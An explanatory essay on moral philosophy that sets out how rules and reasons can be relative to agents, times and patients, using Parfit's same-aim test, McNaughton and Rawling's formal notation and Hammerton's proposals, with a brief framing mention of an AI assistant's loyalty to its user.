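# Reasons Relative to Agents, Times and Beneficiaries, and How to Classify an AI's Loyalty to Its User

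## What it means for a reason to be relative to the agent

In moral philosophy, a reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. For example, the fact that a child is drowning is a reason to jump in after her. Some reasons hold for anyone in a position to act on them, while others depend on who is acting. A mother has a reason to pay for her son's schooling that her neighbours lack. Philosophers call reasons that depend on the identity of the agent *agent-relative*, and the rest *agent-neutral*. Much of ordinary morality seems to depend on this distinction, since people commonly believe that they owe more to their own children than to other people's, and that they must not do certain terrible things even to stop others from doing more of them. The distinction also bears on the newer question of whether an AI assistant whose job is to promote its user's welfare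 has an aim that is relative to the assistant, relative to the user, or not relative at all.

Thomas Nagel distinguished agent-relative from agent-neutral reasons in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), calling them "subjective" and "objective". Matthew Hammerton's *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* (2017) traces the present terms to a 1979 article by Derek Parfit. Nagel thought that classifying a reason requires looking at the general principle behind it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, someone, here called Ann, has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. If all that matters is that the call would make *someone* happy, Ann has equal reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy it as much, and her reason is agent-neutral. If it matters that the call would make *Ann's friend* happy, the principle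 refers back to Ann, and her reason is agent-relative.

The distinction applies to rules and values as well as to reasons. A rule here is a general requirement, such as "keep your promises". A value is what makes one outcome better than another, and it is agent-relative if one of two outcomes can be better from Ann's position and the other better from Ben's. Rules are the easiest of the three to test because a rule specifies what it requires and of whom. Hammerton (2016), in *Patient-Relativity in Morality*, holds that any claim he makes about the relativity of rules translates into a claim about reasons or values, though his 2017 thesis gives a separate account of values.

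### The same-aim test

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) decides whether a rule is relative to the agent by asking what aims it gives people. He uses "aim" broadly, to cover refraining from acts as well as achieving things. On his account, a moral theory that totally forbids five kinds of act gives each person the aim of never acting in those five ways. He also separates ultimate aims from instrumental ones, which are only means to something further. Wealth, for example, is an instrumental aim for everyone except misers, who have it as an ultimate aim.

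An ultimate aim, then, is what a rule tells an agent to bring about for its own sake, and a derived aim is a step that serves it in the agent's particular circumstances. Suppose a rule requires everyone to minimize lying. Hammerton (2020), in *Relativized Rankings*, points out that one person may do this best by punishing liars and another by rewarding honesty. Their derived aims differ, but they have the same ultimate aim, and only ultimate aims matter for Parfit's test: *a rule is agent-relative if it gives different agents different ultimate aims, and agent-neutral if it gives all agents the same one.*

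Hammerton applies the test to two rules that sound much alike:

- Each agent must not kill innocent people.
- Each agent must minimize the killing of innocent people.

Under the ban on killing, Alfred's aim is that Alfred does not kill, and Sita's aim is that Sita does not kill. These are different aims, since Alfred could achieve his while Sita fails at hers. Under the rule to minimize killing, Alfred and Sita share the aim that there be as little killing as possible.

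The two rules usually recommend the same conduct, but they conflict in some unusual cases. Suppose the Mafia credibly threaten to kill several innocent people unless Alfred kills one. The rule to minimize killing requires Alfred to kill, because one killing is fewer than several and it makes no difference who commits them. The ban forbids him to kill, because it gives him the aim that *he* not kill, and the Mafia's killings, however terrible, would not be his.

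Philosophers broadly agree on how to sort a good many other rules. Here are six from a list of ten that Hammerton (2018), in *Distinguishing Agent-Relativity from Agent-Neutrality*, uses, lightly reworded:

| Each agent must... | Alfred's ultimate aim | Sita's ultimate aim | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| care for her children | Alfred cares for Alfred's children | Sita cares for Sita's children | relative |
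| ensure that parents care for their children | parents care for their children | the same | neutral |
| maximize her own well-being | Alfred does as well as possible | Sita does as well as possible | relative |
| maximize general well-being | people in general do as well as possible | the same | neutral |
| maximize the well-being of her friends | Alfred's friends do as well as possible | Sita's friends do as well as possible | relative |
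| ensure that no one is disloyal to the Supreme Leader | no one is disloyal to the Supreme Leader | the same | neutral |

Personal pronouns don't show whether a rule is agent-relative. The ban on killing is relative even though it has no personal pronoun, and the rule about parents and *their* children is neutral even though it has one. Whether a rule requires people to maximize something doesn't show this either, as the two well-being rules in the middle of the table illustrate. An agent-relative rule can also apply to everyone. Egoism, the view that each person ought to maximize her own well-being, does so while giving each person a different aim.

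A rule can favour a particular person without being agent-relative. The Supreme Leader rule, for example, singles out one individual for special treatment, but it is agent-neutral because every agent has the same aim under it.

### Constraints and special duties

Two familiar parts of ordinary morality are agent-relative. A *constraint* forbids acts of a certain type even when performing one is the only way to prevent others from performing more. Anyone who thinks that Alfred must refuse the Mafia accepts a constraint on killing. A *special duty* requires an agent to give priority to people she has some relationship with, such as her children, siblings or friends, even when failing to do so would lead more people to honour relationships of that kind.

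Hammerton illustrates special duties with a case in which a brown snake has bitten three children. One is Kimbo's daughter, and he has no ties to the other two. Kimbo has a single dose of antivenom. His daughter needs all of it to survive, and the other children need half each. He can give the dose to his daughter, or he can let the other children's parents have it, which would save those two children instead. Many people judge that Kimbo ought to save his daughter.

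The common judgement fits the aim that Kimbo save Kimbo's child, which the other parents do not share. It does not fit the shared aim that as many children as possible survive, because more survive if Kimbo gives up the dose. Nor does it fit the shared aim that parents save their own children. The other parents would be the ones giving the medicine, so if Kimbo gives up the dose, two parents save their children, and otherwise only one does.

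None of this proves that Kimbo ought to save his daughter. A utilitarian, who holds that everyone should maximize total happiness, can reply that two lives outweigh one and that the contrary intuition is a mistake. But if the common judgements about Alfred and Kimbo are right, then morality contains agent-relative rules, and a theory without any will get such cases wrong. Philosophers usually call a theory agent-relative if it contains at least one agent-relative rule, and agent-neutral only if all its rules are neutral. This asymmetry makes sense because, as Hammerton explains, any plausible theory will include some neutral rules, such as a general duty to help people, so the dispute is over whether to add relative ones.

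### Can every rule be reworded?

The test seems to depend on how one words the aim. One could say that the rule to minimize killing gives Alfred the aim that *Alfred* minimizes killing, and Sita the aim that *Sita* minimizes killing. Those look like different aims. One can restate any rule's aim in this way, as "that I ensure such-and-such". Every rule would then be agent-relative, and the distinction would no longer separate one kind of rule from another.

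Hammerton, following the philosophers David McNaughton and Piers Rawling, is willing to allow the rewording and denies that it does any damage. The rule to minimize killing also has another reading, equally valid, on which Alfred and Sita share one aim. The ban on killing has no such reading. So he amends the test: *a rule is agent-neutral if and only if some valid interpretation of it gives all agents the same ultimate aim, and it is agent-relative otherwise.*

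The natural way to test whether an interpretation is valid is to check that it preserves what the rule requires in each case. Suppose someone interprets the ban on killing as giving everyone the aim that there be no killing, or as little as possible. In the Mafia case, that aim favours killing one person to save several, which the ban forbids, so the interpretation is not valid.

More ingeniously, Tom Dougherty and Kieran Setiya have argued that a killing meant to stop further killings is a different type of act from a killing done for, say, revenge. Everyone could then share the aim of minimizing killings meant to stop further killings before minimizing any others. Under that aim, Alfred should refuse the Mafia. Hammerton replies with a choice that involves no such killing. Suppose Alfred can ensure either that he does not kill someone out of revenge or that Sita does not, but not both.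 The constraint requires him to ensure that he himself does not kill, but the shared aim gives him no reason to prefer either option.

Another attempt gives everyone the shared aim that each agent ensures that she herself does not kill. This handles the revenge case, because if Alfred restrains Sita, she has not ensured that she does not kill. It fails if Alfred can make Sita ensure this herself. His two options then serve the shared aim equally well, but the constraint still requires him to put his own non-killing first.

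A sceptic might accept the common verdict in the Mafia case and have no similar intuition in the revenge case. For her, a shared aim may be all that morality requires. But then she has replaced "each agent must not kill" with a weaker rule, since the original forbids Alfred's revenge killing whatever Sita does.

### McNaughton and Rawling's form

Parfit's test relies on an intuitive sense of what a rule's aim is. In 1991 McNaughton and Rawling proposed a criterion that one can read off the structure of the rule. They write every rule in the form

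(x)(x should ensure [...])

where the opening (x) means "for every agent x" and the square brackets hold whatever x should ensure. The two rules about killing become:

(x)(x should ensure [x does not kill])

(x)(x should ensure [(y)(y does not kill)])

We find what the ban requires of Alfred by replacing x with "Alfred" throughout, so that the brackets contain "Alfred does not kill". For Sita, they contain "Sita does not kill". In the rule to minimize killing, the brackets contain only y, and (y) means "for every person y", so their contents are the same whether x is Alfred or Sita. A rule is agent-relative if the x that stands for the acting agent occurs again inside the brackets, and agent-neutral if it does not.

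There is one qualification, which is the formal counterpart of the amended test. The x inside the brackets has to be *ineliminable*. One can write the rule to minimize killing as

(x)(x should ensure [x ensures that (y)(y does not kill)])

and now there is an x in the brackets. But the shorter formula without it means the same thing, so this x does not count. Compare the duty of each agent to care for her own children:

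(x)(x should ensure [(y)(if y is x's child, then x cares for y)])

Here we cannot rewrite the rule to remove the x without changing the duty. Conditions on when a rule applies, such as "whenever she is able to", go outside the brackets, so they don't affect the classification.

The word "ensure" causes problems in this form. Hammerton imagines a man named Lee who shoots at the President, intending to kill him, and misses only because the President happens to turn his head. Lee has not killed the President, but it would be odd to say he ensured that he didn't. The word also fails for minimizing rules. A superhero who prevents every killing he can, but cannot be in two places at once, has minimized killing without ensuring that nobody kills. Hammerton therefore lets the verb vary from rule to rule. Under the ban on killing, x must "act such that" x does not kill; under the minimizing rule,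 x must go as far as x can towards making it true that there is minimal killing. This seems right, and it doesn't change the criterion, since one still looks for an ineliminable x in the brackets. All the examples above keep their classification.

The formal version also relies less on the word "aim", which is hard to defend if taken literally. Hammerton describes a man, Lennie, who has never considered that morality might forbid killing, and who never kills anyone because the thought never appeals to him. Lennie obeys the ban on killing without having the aim that the ban supposedly gives him. So talk of rules "giving" people aims is a metaphor. It refers to the state of affairs in the brackets, which for an agent-relative rule differs from one agent to the next. Rival definitions classify some cases differently. The one the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours, for instance, allows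 a reason against committing violent assault to be agent-neutral.

### Slots other than the agent

In McNaughton and Rawling's form, x is a slot that a particular agent fills, but the notation allows slots for more than agents. Every act happens at some time, so a rule could have a slot for the time of action and give Alfred one ultimate aim today and a different one tomorrow. Hammerton lists other things on which a ranking of outcomes might depend: place, possible world, and the identity of the *patient*, a being whom an act affects and whose treatment matters morally. He even doubts whether "agent" is the right name for the original slot. A three-year-old may not be a full moral agent, yet may still be correct to judge outcomes differently according to whether they involve her. If so, the slot is for whoever is evaluating the outcome, whether or not she is the one who acts.

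Parfit asked whether changing the agent changes the ultimate aim or only the steps that serve it. We can ask the same question about each of these candidates. For time, we need only change Alfred's predicament slightly, by replacing the Mafia with his own future self.

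## Rules that depend on the time of action

Hammerton's version of the story is about a man called Raskolnikov, like the murderer in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*. Homicidal thoughts are gradually taking over his mind. He correctly judges that he will give in to them in the next few days and kill several innocent people, and that he can prevent this only by killing one innocent person now. Perhaps this would work because the police would lock him up straight away, or because one killing would rid him of the urge.

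The ban on killing doesn't settle what he should do. It gives him the aim that Raskolnikov does not kill, and he will fail at that whichever option he takes. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, points out that making a constraint agent-relative explains why Alfred must not kill to stop others from killing, but gives an agent no guidance when the killings she could prevent are her own. To get an answer we have to make the ban more specific, and there are two natural ways to do so:

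- Each agent must minimize her own killings.
- Each agent must not kill now.

The rule to minimize one's own killings and the rule not to kill now are both agent-relative, and both forbid Alfred to kill for the Mafia. But the first requires Raskolnikov to kill one person now, because he would otherwise kill several, while the second forbids this whatever he will do later.

Under the first rule, Raskolnikov's aim on both Monday and Thursday is to kill as few people as possible over his whole life. Under the second, his aim on Monday is not to kill on Monday, and his aim on Thursday is not to kill on Thursday. The Monday and Thursday aims are different because he could achieve either one and fail at the other. A rule is *time-relative* if it gives one agent different ultimate aims at different times, and *time-neutral* if it gives the agent the same ultimate aim at all times. Some authors say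 "moment-relative" and "moment-neutral" instead.

A rule can single out a particular time without being time-relative, just as the Supreme Leader rule singles out a person without being agent-relative. A requirement to ensure that nobody kills on 1 January 2030 gives everyone the same aim on every day of the year.

### Adding a variable for time

In his thesis, Hammerton extends McNaughton and Rawling's notation with a variable t, which ranges over all times. Every rule now begins with (x)(t), meaning "for every agent x and every time t". With the verbs adjusted as in the earlier examples, the two rules become:

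(x)(t)(x should at t go as far as x can towards making it true that [there is minimal killing by x])

(x)(t)(x should at t act such that [x does not kill at t])

For Raskolnikov on Monday, the brackets in the second rule contain "Raskolnikov does not kill on Monday", and on Thursday they contain "Raskolnikov does not kill on Thursday". The brackets in the first rule contain no t, so their contents stay the same. A rule is time-relative if the t that stands for the time of action appears inside the brackets and cannot be eliminated, and time-neutral otherwise.

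Adding (t) to the front of a time-neutral rule does not change what it requires. Telling someone to minimize her killings is the same as telling her, at every time, to minimize her killings. We can therefore put any rule into this form and then look inside the brackets.

The x and the t are separate variables, so a rule could in principle have either one in its brackets without the other. The rule to minimize one's own killings has only the x. For a rule with only the t, Hammerton borrows an example from John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991). Suppose that whenever there are miners trapped underground, everyone must do whatever will give them the best chance of rescue. Suppose also that people must spend everything they have on the miners trapped now, even if this leaves nothing for a larger number who will need rescuing later. One could write this as:

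(x)(t)(x should at t go as far as x can towards making it true that [(y)(if y is a miner trapped at t, then y is saved)])

The rule is agent-neutral because the brackets contain no x, so everybody has the same aim at any one time. It is also time-relative, because the aim changes from saving Monday's miners on Monday to saving Thursday's miners on Thursday.

It may be a bad rule. Most people would probably want a rescue service to keep something in reserve, and Hammerton offers the example only to show that such a rule is possible. That is enough to show that relativity to times does not depend on relativity to agents. There are four combinations:

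| Each agent must... | Alfred's aim on Monday | Alfred's aim on Thursday | Sita's aim on Monday | Agent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximize total pleasure | there is as much pleasure as possible | the same | the same | neutral | neutral |
| save the miners trapped now | Monday's miners are saved | Thursday's miners are saved | Monday's miners are saved | neutral | relative |
| minimize her own killings | Alfred kills as few people as possible | the same | Sita kills as few people as possible | relative | neutral |
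| not kill now | Alfred does not kill on Monday | Alfred does not kill on Thursday | Sita does not kill on Monday | relative | relative |

### Killing now to kill less later

Philosophers who accept a constraint on killing disagree about which of the last two rows describes it. Frances Kamm, Richard Brook, Jennie Louise and Johnson hold that Raskolnikov must not kill now. Douglas Portmore, in *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), and Lopez and colleagues, in *Side Constraints and the Structure of Commonsense Ethics* (2009), hold that people may violate a constraint to minimize their own violations of it.

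The argument for minimizing starts from the fact that Raskolnikov is going to kill somebody. The constraint is supposed to give him a special concern with his own killings, so it would be odd if it required the option on which he kills more people. It is also unclear why the order of events should matter. In his paper on patients, Hammerton imagines that Alfred owes one colleague a report tonight and owes five others equally important work tomorrow. Alfred cannot do it all, so he is going to let somebody down. The first colleague's claim does not seem to outweigh the other five just because it falls due earlier.

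The opposing argument concerns the person Raskolnikov would kill. If Alfred may not kill her to save several people from the Mafia, it is hard to see how Raskolnikov could justify killing her to save several people he would otherwise kill himself. In both cases she dies so that several others can live. Raskolnikov can add only that he will have killed fewer people, which seems a poor justification to give his victim. Hammerton describes this as a worry about focusing excessively on clean hands at the expense of the victim's rights.

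Kamm supports this point with a case in which a man has planted a bomb that will kill five people. He can stop it only by shooting a sixth person and putting the body over the bomb. Most people think he must not shoot. Kamm argues that if the constraint on killing were about the agent's relation to his own victims, he would have that same relation to the five if he let the bomb go off, so it should be permissible for him to shoot. She concludes that the constraint must rest on something about the victim.

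Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, replies that Kamm has picked the wrong relation. On his view, the basic restriction is against treating people as mere means, which is roughly using someone for an end without her consent when she could reasonably withhold it. The bomber treated all five people this way when he planted the bomb, and he can't undo that even if the bomb never explodes. If he shoots, he treats a sixth person this way too. So a man who wants to minimize how often he treats people as mere means has no reason to shoot.

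Portmore uses a second case to show that his view is not about clean hands. You have given Valentino two doses of a slow poison, though one would have killed him. Yasmin has given one dose each to Vladimir and Vasily. You now get enough antidote to counteract two doses. If your aim were to minimize the murders you commit, you would have to give it all to Valentino. Portmore thinks you can save the other two instead, since all three have already been treated as mere means and the remaining question is how many die.

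These replies seem right about the bomb and the poison, but they change the rule. A plain rule to minimize one's own killings still requires the bomber to shoot, as Kamm objected. Neither case resembles Raskolnikov's, because he has not yet done anything to his later victims.

Portmore borrows a case from Lopez and colleagues in which all the wrongs are still to come. Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house, all within one week, but finds that he can help either Mark or both Bill and Frank. Portmore thinks Joe should break his promise to Mark. But if the choice were between Joe keeping his promise to Mark and another man, David, keeping promises to Bill and Frank, he thinks Joe should help Mark. Mark has the same claim on Joe in both cases, so Portmore concludes that the difference lies in Joe's special responsibility for his own promises.

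This is the best evidence for the view that one may minimize one's own violations, but it's weaker than it looks. In the case as Portmore quotes it, Mark's move could come first, last or in between, and the order matters. Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, separates two versions of a similar case. Sylvia has made promises to César, Asha and Beth, and she can keep either the one to César or the other two. If all three fall due now, Sylvia will let César down even if she cares only about the promises she breaks *now*, because that means breaking one promise instead of two. The two sides disagree only if César's promise is due now and the others next week. Portmore's verdict about Joe may be appealing partly because of the version in which everything happens at once. When the promises fall due at different times, Hammerton thinks many people may favor keeping the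 earliest.

Letting Mark down also differs from killing someone. Joe lets Mark down because Joe is short of time, and Mark plays no part in how Joe helps Bill and Frank, whereas Raskolnikov's plan works only if his victim dies. So one could agree with Portmore about Joe and still forbid Raskolnikov to kill.

Portmore considers a mixed view of this sort, on which restrictions that protect everyone, such as the one against killing, rest on the victim's status, and duties to particular people, such as promisees, rest on the agent's responsibility. He doubts that there is a principled line between the two. For example, if you lock someone in a room without water and he dies of thirst, it is unclear whether you have violated the general restriction against killing or a special duty to look after someone you made dependent on you. He also thinks that a single explanation of all restrictions would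 be more satisfying. Neither point seems decisive, because a distinction can survive some hard cases, and promises and killings may not have the same explanation.

### Two complications

Raskolnikov's case is less clear than it first appears. Portmore doubts that anyone can construct a case in which a person must treat someone as a mere means now to avoid doing it to more people later, and in which all these acts are equally free. If Raskolnikov will still be able to control himself on Thursday, he can refrain both today and on Thursday, and Portmore thinks he should refrain today because that is part of the best thing he can do, which is to kill nobody. If he will have lost control by Thursday, his later killings will be less free than the one he is considering now, and may not be wrongs of the same kind. A strong feeling that he must not kill now may depend on one of these facts. Promises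 are clearer test cases, since Sylvia can be fully in control of herself and still unable to be in two places at once.

Portmore's current view is also more cautious than the label "permits minimizing" suggests. He holds that people should generally not murder someone now, even in order to commit fewer murders over time. But he would allow a murder that was the only way to prevent hundreds of murders by others, or dozens by oneself. He therefore gives more weight to preventing one's own future murders than to preventing murders by others.

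More recent defenders of the stricter rule have tried to explain it in a way that still refers to the agent. In *Constraints, You, and Your Victims*, Steuwer bases constraints on the relation between an agent and the people she would wrong, and argues that this explains why she may not violate a constraint even to minimize her own violations. If this argument works, we can accept the victim's complaint and still hold that constraints depend partly on who is acting.

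The stricter rule also has a gap. Suppose that Raskolnikov could prevent his later killings by checking himself into a hospital on Monday. He clearly should, but "do not kill now" gives him no reason to, because he won't kill anyone on Monday either way. In his thesis, Hammerton fills this gap by adding the rule to minimize one's own killings at a lower priority, so that it applies wherever the rule against killing now leaves the choice open. Both sides then agree that Raskolnikov should try to keep his lifetime total of killings down, but they disagree about whether he may kill someone to do so.

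One way to try to avoid the dispute is to keep the plain ban, "each agent must not kill", and accept that some situations leave no permissible option. Hammerton objects that this would leave people without advice in cases where they plainly need it. If Sylvia cannot keep all three promises, she violates the corresponding ban on breaking promises whether she breaks one or two, and the ban gives her no reason not to break all three. As Hammerton reports, Johnson accepts that every option is wrong in such a case when the promises fall due together, but holds that Sylvia ought to break only one, because the balance of moral reasons favours it. This gives her the advice she needs but, as Johnson acknowledges, it means that "wrong" no longer settles what someone ought to do.

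### Ranking outcomes from a time

So far the stricter rule has been a prohibition, but a ranking of outcomes can give the same verdict. This matters to consequentialists, who judge whether an act is right by how good its outcome is. If the same ranking applies to everyone and counts only the number of killings, then Alfred should kill for the Mafia and Raskolnikov should kill now. Hammerton describes how to change both verdicts by letting the ranking depend on who is acting and when.

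Suppose the ranking of outcomes depends only on the agent. Relative to each agent, any killing by her is worse than any number of killings by others, and more killings by her are worse than fewer. If each agent should do what is best relative to her, Alfred should refuse the Mafia, but Raskolnikov should kill now, because killing one person ranks above killing several. This is another form of the rule to minimize one's own killings.

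To get the stricter verdict, we add the time. Relative to an agent at time t, her killing an innocent person at t is now worse than any number of killings by others, and also worse than any number of killings by her at other times. On Monday, Raskolnikov has two possible outcomes to compare:

- He kills one person on Monday.
- He kills several people on Thursday.

Raskolnikov kills on Monday only in the first outcome, so that outcome is the worse of the two relative to him on Monday, and he refrains. Those who think a constraint gives way when enough lives are at stake can replace "any number" with "fewer than n", where n is the number at which it gives way. The ranking also needs a lower tier, in which fewer killings by him over time are better than more, to give him a reason to go to the hospital.

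This ranking reverses as time passes. Relative to Raskolnikov on Thursday, the killings on Thursday are the worst thing that could happen, and it would have been better if he had killed one person on Monday. So he acts rightly in not killing anyone on Monday, but by Thursday he can correctly wish that he had. That looks like a kind of inconsistency. In *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, Côté (2021) argues from widely accepted consistency constraints on choice that people have a duty, not just a permission, to violate fewer rights now when this is the only way to stop themselves from violating more later.

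Someone who accepts constraints can answer that rankings already conflict between people. Alfred's refusal is best relative to Alfred, even though others may correctly wish that he had given in, and few defenders of constraints find this troubling. If rankings can differ between Alfred and Sita, perhaps they can also differ between Monday and Thursday. Some philosophers even defend the stricter rule with Parfit's claim that a theory must treat agents and times alike. But the answer is harder to accept for times than for people, because Alfred and Sita can each act well by their own rankings, while Raskolnikov has a single life to plan and knows on Monday that he will regret his choice. This seems to be the most serious difficulty for the stricter rule, as the victim's complaint is for its rival.

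The complaint depends on the fact that, in all these cases, the person wronged now is not among the people the agent would wrong later. If Sylvia had made all three promises to César, he would presumably prefer that she break one and keep two, and it would no longer be obvious on whose behalf anyone could object.

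## Hammerton's proposal that reasons can be relative to the patient

*Patient-Relativity in Morality* is about cases like César's, in which the same person loses from one broken promise and gains from several kept ones. Hammerton uses them to argue that what someone should do can depend on who the patient is, as well as on the agent and the time. He therefore proposes a distinction between *patient-relative* and *patient-neutral* rules, alongside the existing ones for agents and times. In 2020 he withdrew the word "relative" for such rules, but he still holds that who the patient is can matter morally.

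### One promisee or six

Hammerton starts from the case in which Alfred has promised one colleague, here called Marvin, a report tonight and has promised five others equally important work tomorrow. If Alfred writes the report, he will break all five of tomorrow's promises. If he starts on tomorrow's work now, he will break only the promise to Marvin.

Someone who thinks people must keep whichever promise is due now will tell Alfred to write the report. Besides the worry about clean hands, she could argue that if Alfred didn't write it, he would be using Marvin, and his commitment to Marvin, as a means of keeping his other promises.

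Now suppose that Alfred made all six promises to Marvin. Hammerton thinks many people who gave the strict answer before will now say that Alfred should break tonight's promise. He points out that neglecting the report leaves Marvin worse off when there are six promisees, but better off when he is the only one, since he would rather Alfred broke one promise to him than five. With six promisees, Marvin could also complain that Alfred had treated him unfairly by neglecting him for other people's advantage, but he can't when the advantage is his own. So a person might hold that the constraint on promise-breaking is time-relative when the promisees are different people and time-neutral when they are the same person.

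Friendship seems to work the same way. Sita can support her friend Ruth today, but doing so will cause resentment that makes it hard for her to support Ruth on many later occasions. If Sita holds back today, she will be a better friend to Ruth in the long run. Many people think one must not neglect a friend now in order to neglect *other* friends less in future, but they would accept Sita holding back for Ruth's sake.

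Promises and friendships both create special duties, so Hammerton adds an example about a duty that people owe to everyone, the duty not to steal. Rudi has set up a scam that will take $100 from Suki's bank account on five occasions over the next month. The scam is hard to undo, and his only way to stop it is to steal $100 from her now, which might set off a warning system. Hammerton expects many people to say that Rudi should steal the $100, but that he should not steal from Suki to prevent his later thefts from other people. Hammerton admits that plausible cases of this kind are hard to construct. This one would be more convincing if it were clear why Rudi can't phone the bank.

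In all three cases, the agent prevents his or her own later wrongs. Hammerton also considers a case in which the later wrongs are other people's. Suppose that five people will keep their promises to Marvin only if Alfred breaks his, and that Alfred cannot ask Marvin to release him. Marvin would still be better off if Alfred broke the promise. But Alfred would otherwise have kept all his promises, and it may be unfair to make him do something wrong because of how others will behave. Hammerton thinks this complaint may be even stronger for friendship, because a friendship is good for both friends and Sita would give up something of her own. He therefore finds it most plausible that the patient's identity affects whether a constraint is time-relative, but he allows that it could also affect whether the constraint is agent-relative.

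### Two rules and a formal test

It is tempting to describe the patient's identity as a switch that turns time-relativity on and off. Hammerton uses this metaphor himself but finds it a little misleading, because it suggests a single rule that changes its character from case to case. He thinks that a theory with these verdicts contains two rules, which one could put like this:

- *Same patient:* each agent must break as few as possible of her promises to any one person.
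- *Different patients:* each agent must never break a promise to one person so as to reduce promise-breaking to other people.

Under the same-patient rule, Alfred should break tonight's promise if he made all six to Marvin, but under the different-patient rule he should keep it if he made the other five to other people. A theory could include just one of these rules, but Hammerton expects plausible theories to have both, since it would be strange to single out same-patient cases and then treat different-patient cases the same way.

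He defines a rule as patient-relative if and only if a full statement of it has to refer to the numerical identity of a patient. Two descriptions pick out numerically identical people when they pick out the same person, rather than two very similar people. The plain rule to minimize one's own promise-breaking is patient-neutral, because it applies in the same way whether Alfred has six promisees or one.

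Hammerton also gives a formal version. With the verb adjusted as before, the different-patient rule becomes:

(x)(t)(x should at t act such that [(y)(z)(if y ≠ z, then x does not break a promise to y at t in order to keep more promises to z)])

Here y and z range over patients, and "y ≠ z" means they are different people. A rule is patient-relative if the brackets contain an identity sign, either = or ≠, that one cannot eliminate. In his thesis, Hammerton adds that the sign must connect variables that stand for patients. This seems necessary because a rule requiring each agent to prevent killings by people other than herself would also need a ≠ in its brackets, but that sign would distinguish one killer from another.

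Taken literally, the formal test classifies the same-patient rule as patient-neutral, although Hammerton intends it to be patient-relative. He does not put the rule into symbols. One could start it with "for all y and z, if y = z, then...", but in any sentence of that form one can delete the condition and replace z with y. The rule then requires x to break as few promises as possible to each person y, and it contains no identity sign. Hammerton's informal definition may classify the rule correctly, since the rule still requires x to consider promises to each person separately, but then we need to know what counts as a reference to identity when there is no sign for it.

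The different-patient rule also needs repair. If Sylvia's promises to César, Asha and Beth all fall due now, and she has to break a promise to one person to keep a promise to another, the rule forbids everything she can do. One could avoid this by limiting the rule to cases where the other promises fall due later. Hammerton suggests a similar change to the plain time-relative rule, which he says one could restate as a rule to minimize one's promise-breaking at each moment.

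### Combining agents, times and patients

If we accept Hammerton's definition, there are three separate questions to ask about any rule, and so eight possible combinations of answers. He gives an example of each, all about promises:

| | Agent | Time | Patient | Each agent must... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neutral | neutral | neutral | see to it that people break as few promises as possible |
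| 2 | neutral | neutral | relative | see to it that people break as few promises as possible to any one person |
| 3 | neutral | relative | neutral | see to it that people break as few promises as possible now |
| 4 | neutral | relative | relative | see to it that people break as few promises as possible now to any one person |
| 5 | relative | neutral | neutral | break as few promises as possible herself |
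| 6 | relative | neutral | relative | break as few promises as possible herself to any one person |
| 7 | relative | relative | neutral | never break a promise, whatever happens later |
| 8 | relative | relative | relative | never break a promise to a person, whatever happens later to that person |

Row 6 is the same-patient rule, which is relative to the agent but not to the time. Parfit thought no acceptable theory could contain this combination, and Hammerton uses the rule as a counterexample. The rule in row 8 has the opposite effect, since under it Alfred should write tonight's report even if all six promises are to Marvin. A patient-relative rule therefore may or may not favour breaking one promise to a person to keep several others to them.

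Hammerton finds one entailment among the rows, from the rule in row 7 to the rule in row 8. If Alfred must never break a promise, whatever happens later, then he must not break one to Marvin, whatever happens later to Marvin. The rule in row 8 does not entail the rule in row 7, because it leaves open whether Alfred may break his promise to Marvin for the sake of his five other colleagues.

Hammerton points out that the rules in rows 1 and 2 can conflict, so row 1 does not similarly entail row 2, even though a rule to minimize all promise-breaking seems to cover promise-breaking to each person. Suppose that if Alfred breaks one promise to Marvin, other people will keep two promises to Marvin that they would otherwise break, but will break three to Ruth that they would otherwise keep. Under the rule in row 1, Alfred should keep his promise, because then people break two promises in all instead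 of four. Under the rule in row 2, as Hammerton understands it, he should break it, because then Marvin suffers one broken promise instead of two. But it is hard to see why that rule should favor Marvin here rather than Ruth, who does better if Alfred keeps his promise. Hammerton does not discuss how to settle such conflicts between patients, but a full statement of the rule would have to.

### Support from Kant and Scanlon

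Hammerton supports patient-relative rules with intuitions about Marvin, Ruth and Suki, and he also looks for moral theories that would explain these intuitions. He starts with Kant's humanity formula, under which we must always treat people as ends in themselves and never as mere means. If Alfred breaks his promise to Marvin for the sake of promises to five other colleagues, he might be treating Marvin as a mere means to keeping those promises, whereas if he breaks it for the sake of five other promises to Marvin, he acts out of concern for Marvin and so might be treating him as an end.

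Hammerton argues that the formula relies on a patient-relative rule to explain the two verdicts, even though it doesn't mention whether the patients are the same or different. He points out that "mere means" and "end in itself" are vague, and asks what they would have to mean for the formula to give these verdicts. On the interpretation he offers, Alfred treats someone as a mere means if he uses her for the goal of a numerically distinct person, and as an end if he uses her for a goal of her own. This interpretation makes the formula patient-relative because it refers to the identity of patients. Hammerton suspects that the same is true of every plausible interpretation that gives the right verdicts, but he does not try to prove it.

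His interpretation seems too broad. Someone who takes a taxi to a party uses the driver for a goal that isn't the driver's, and nobody thinks this is wrong if she pays. Portmore's definition, which depends on whether people could reasonably withhold their consent, avoids this problem and doesn't mention numerical identity. Marvin could perhaps reasonably withhold his consent when other people benefit but not when he does, and the definition would then explain the difference between the two cases without a patient-relative rule.

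Alfred also may not be using Marvin at all, since Marvin, like Mark in Joe's case, plays no part in how Alfred helps the others. In *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, Hammerton says that using someone as a mere means is not at stake when Sylvia's three promises fall due together, and it is hard to see why it should be when they fall due on different days. The Kantian explanation works better for Rudi, who would be taking Suki's money to stop other thefts.

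Buckland (2021), in *Agent-Relativity and the Status of Deontological Restrictions*, welcomes the Kantian basis for patient-relativity but adds that the Kantian formula is still fundamentally agent-relative, because it gives each agent a different aim. This is compatible with Hammerton's view, since a rule can be relative to both agent and patient. Buckland also warns against confusing patient-relativity with the idea that constraints rest on the victim's inviolable status. That idea concerns why it is wrong to kill or betray someone, whereas patient-relativity concerns whether it matters that the person an agent wrongs now is the same person she would wrong later. Someone could accept either without the other.

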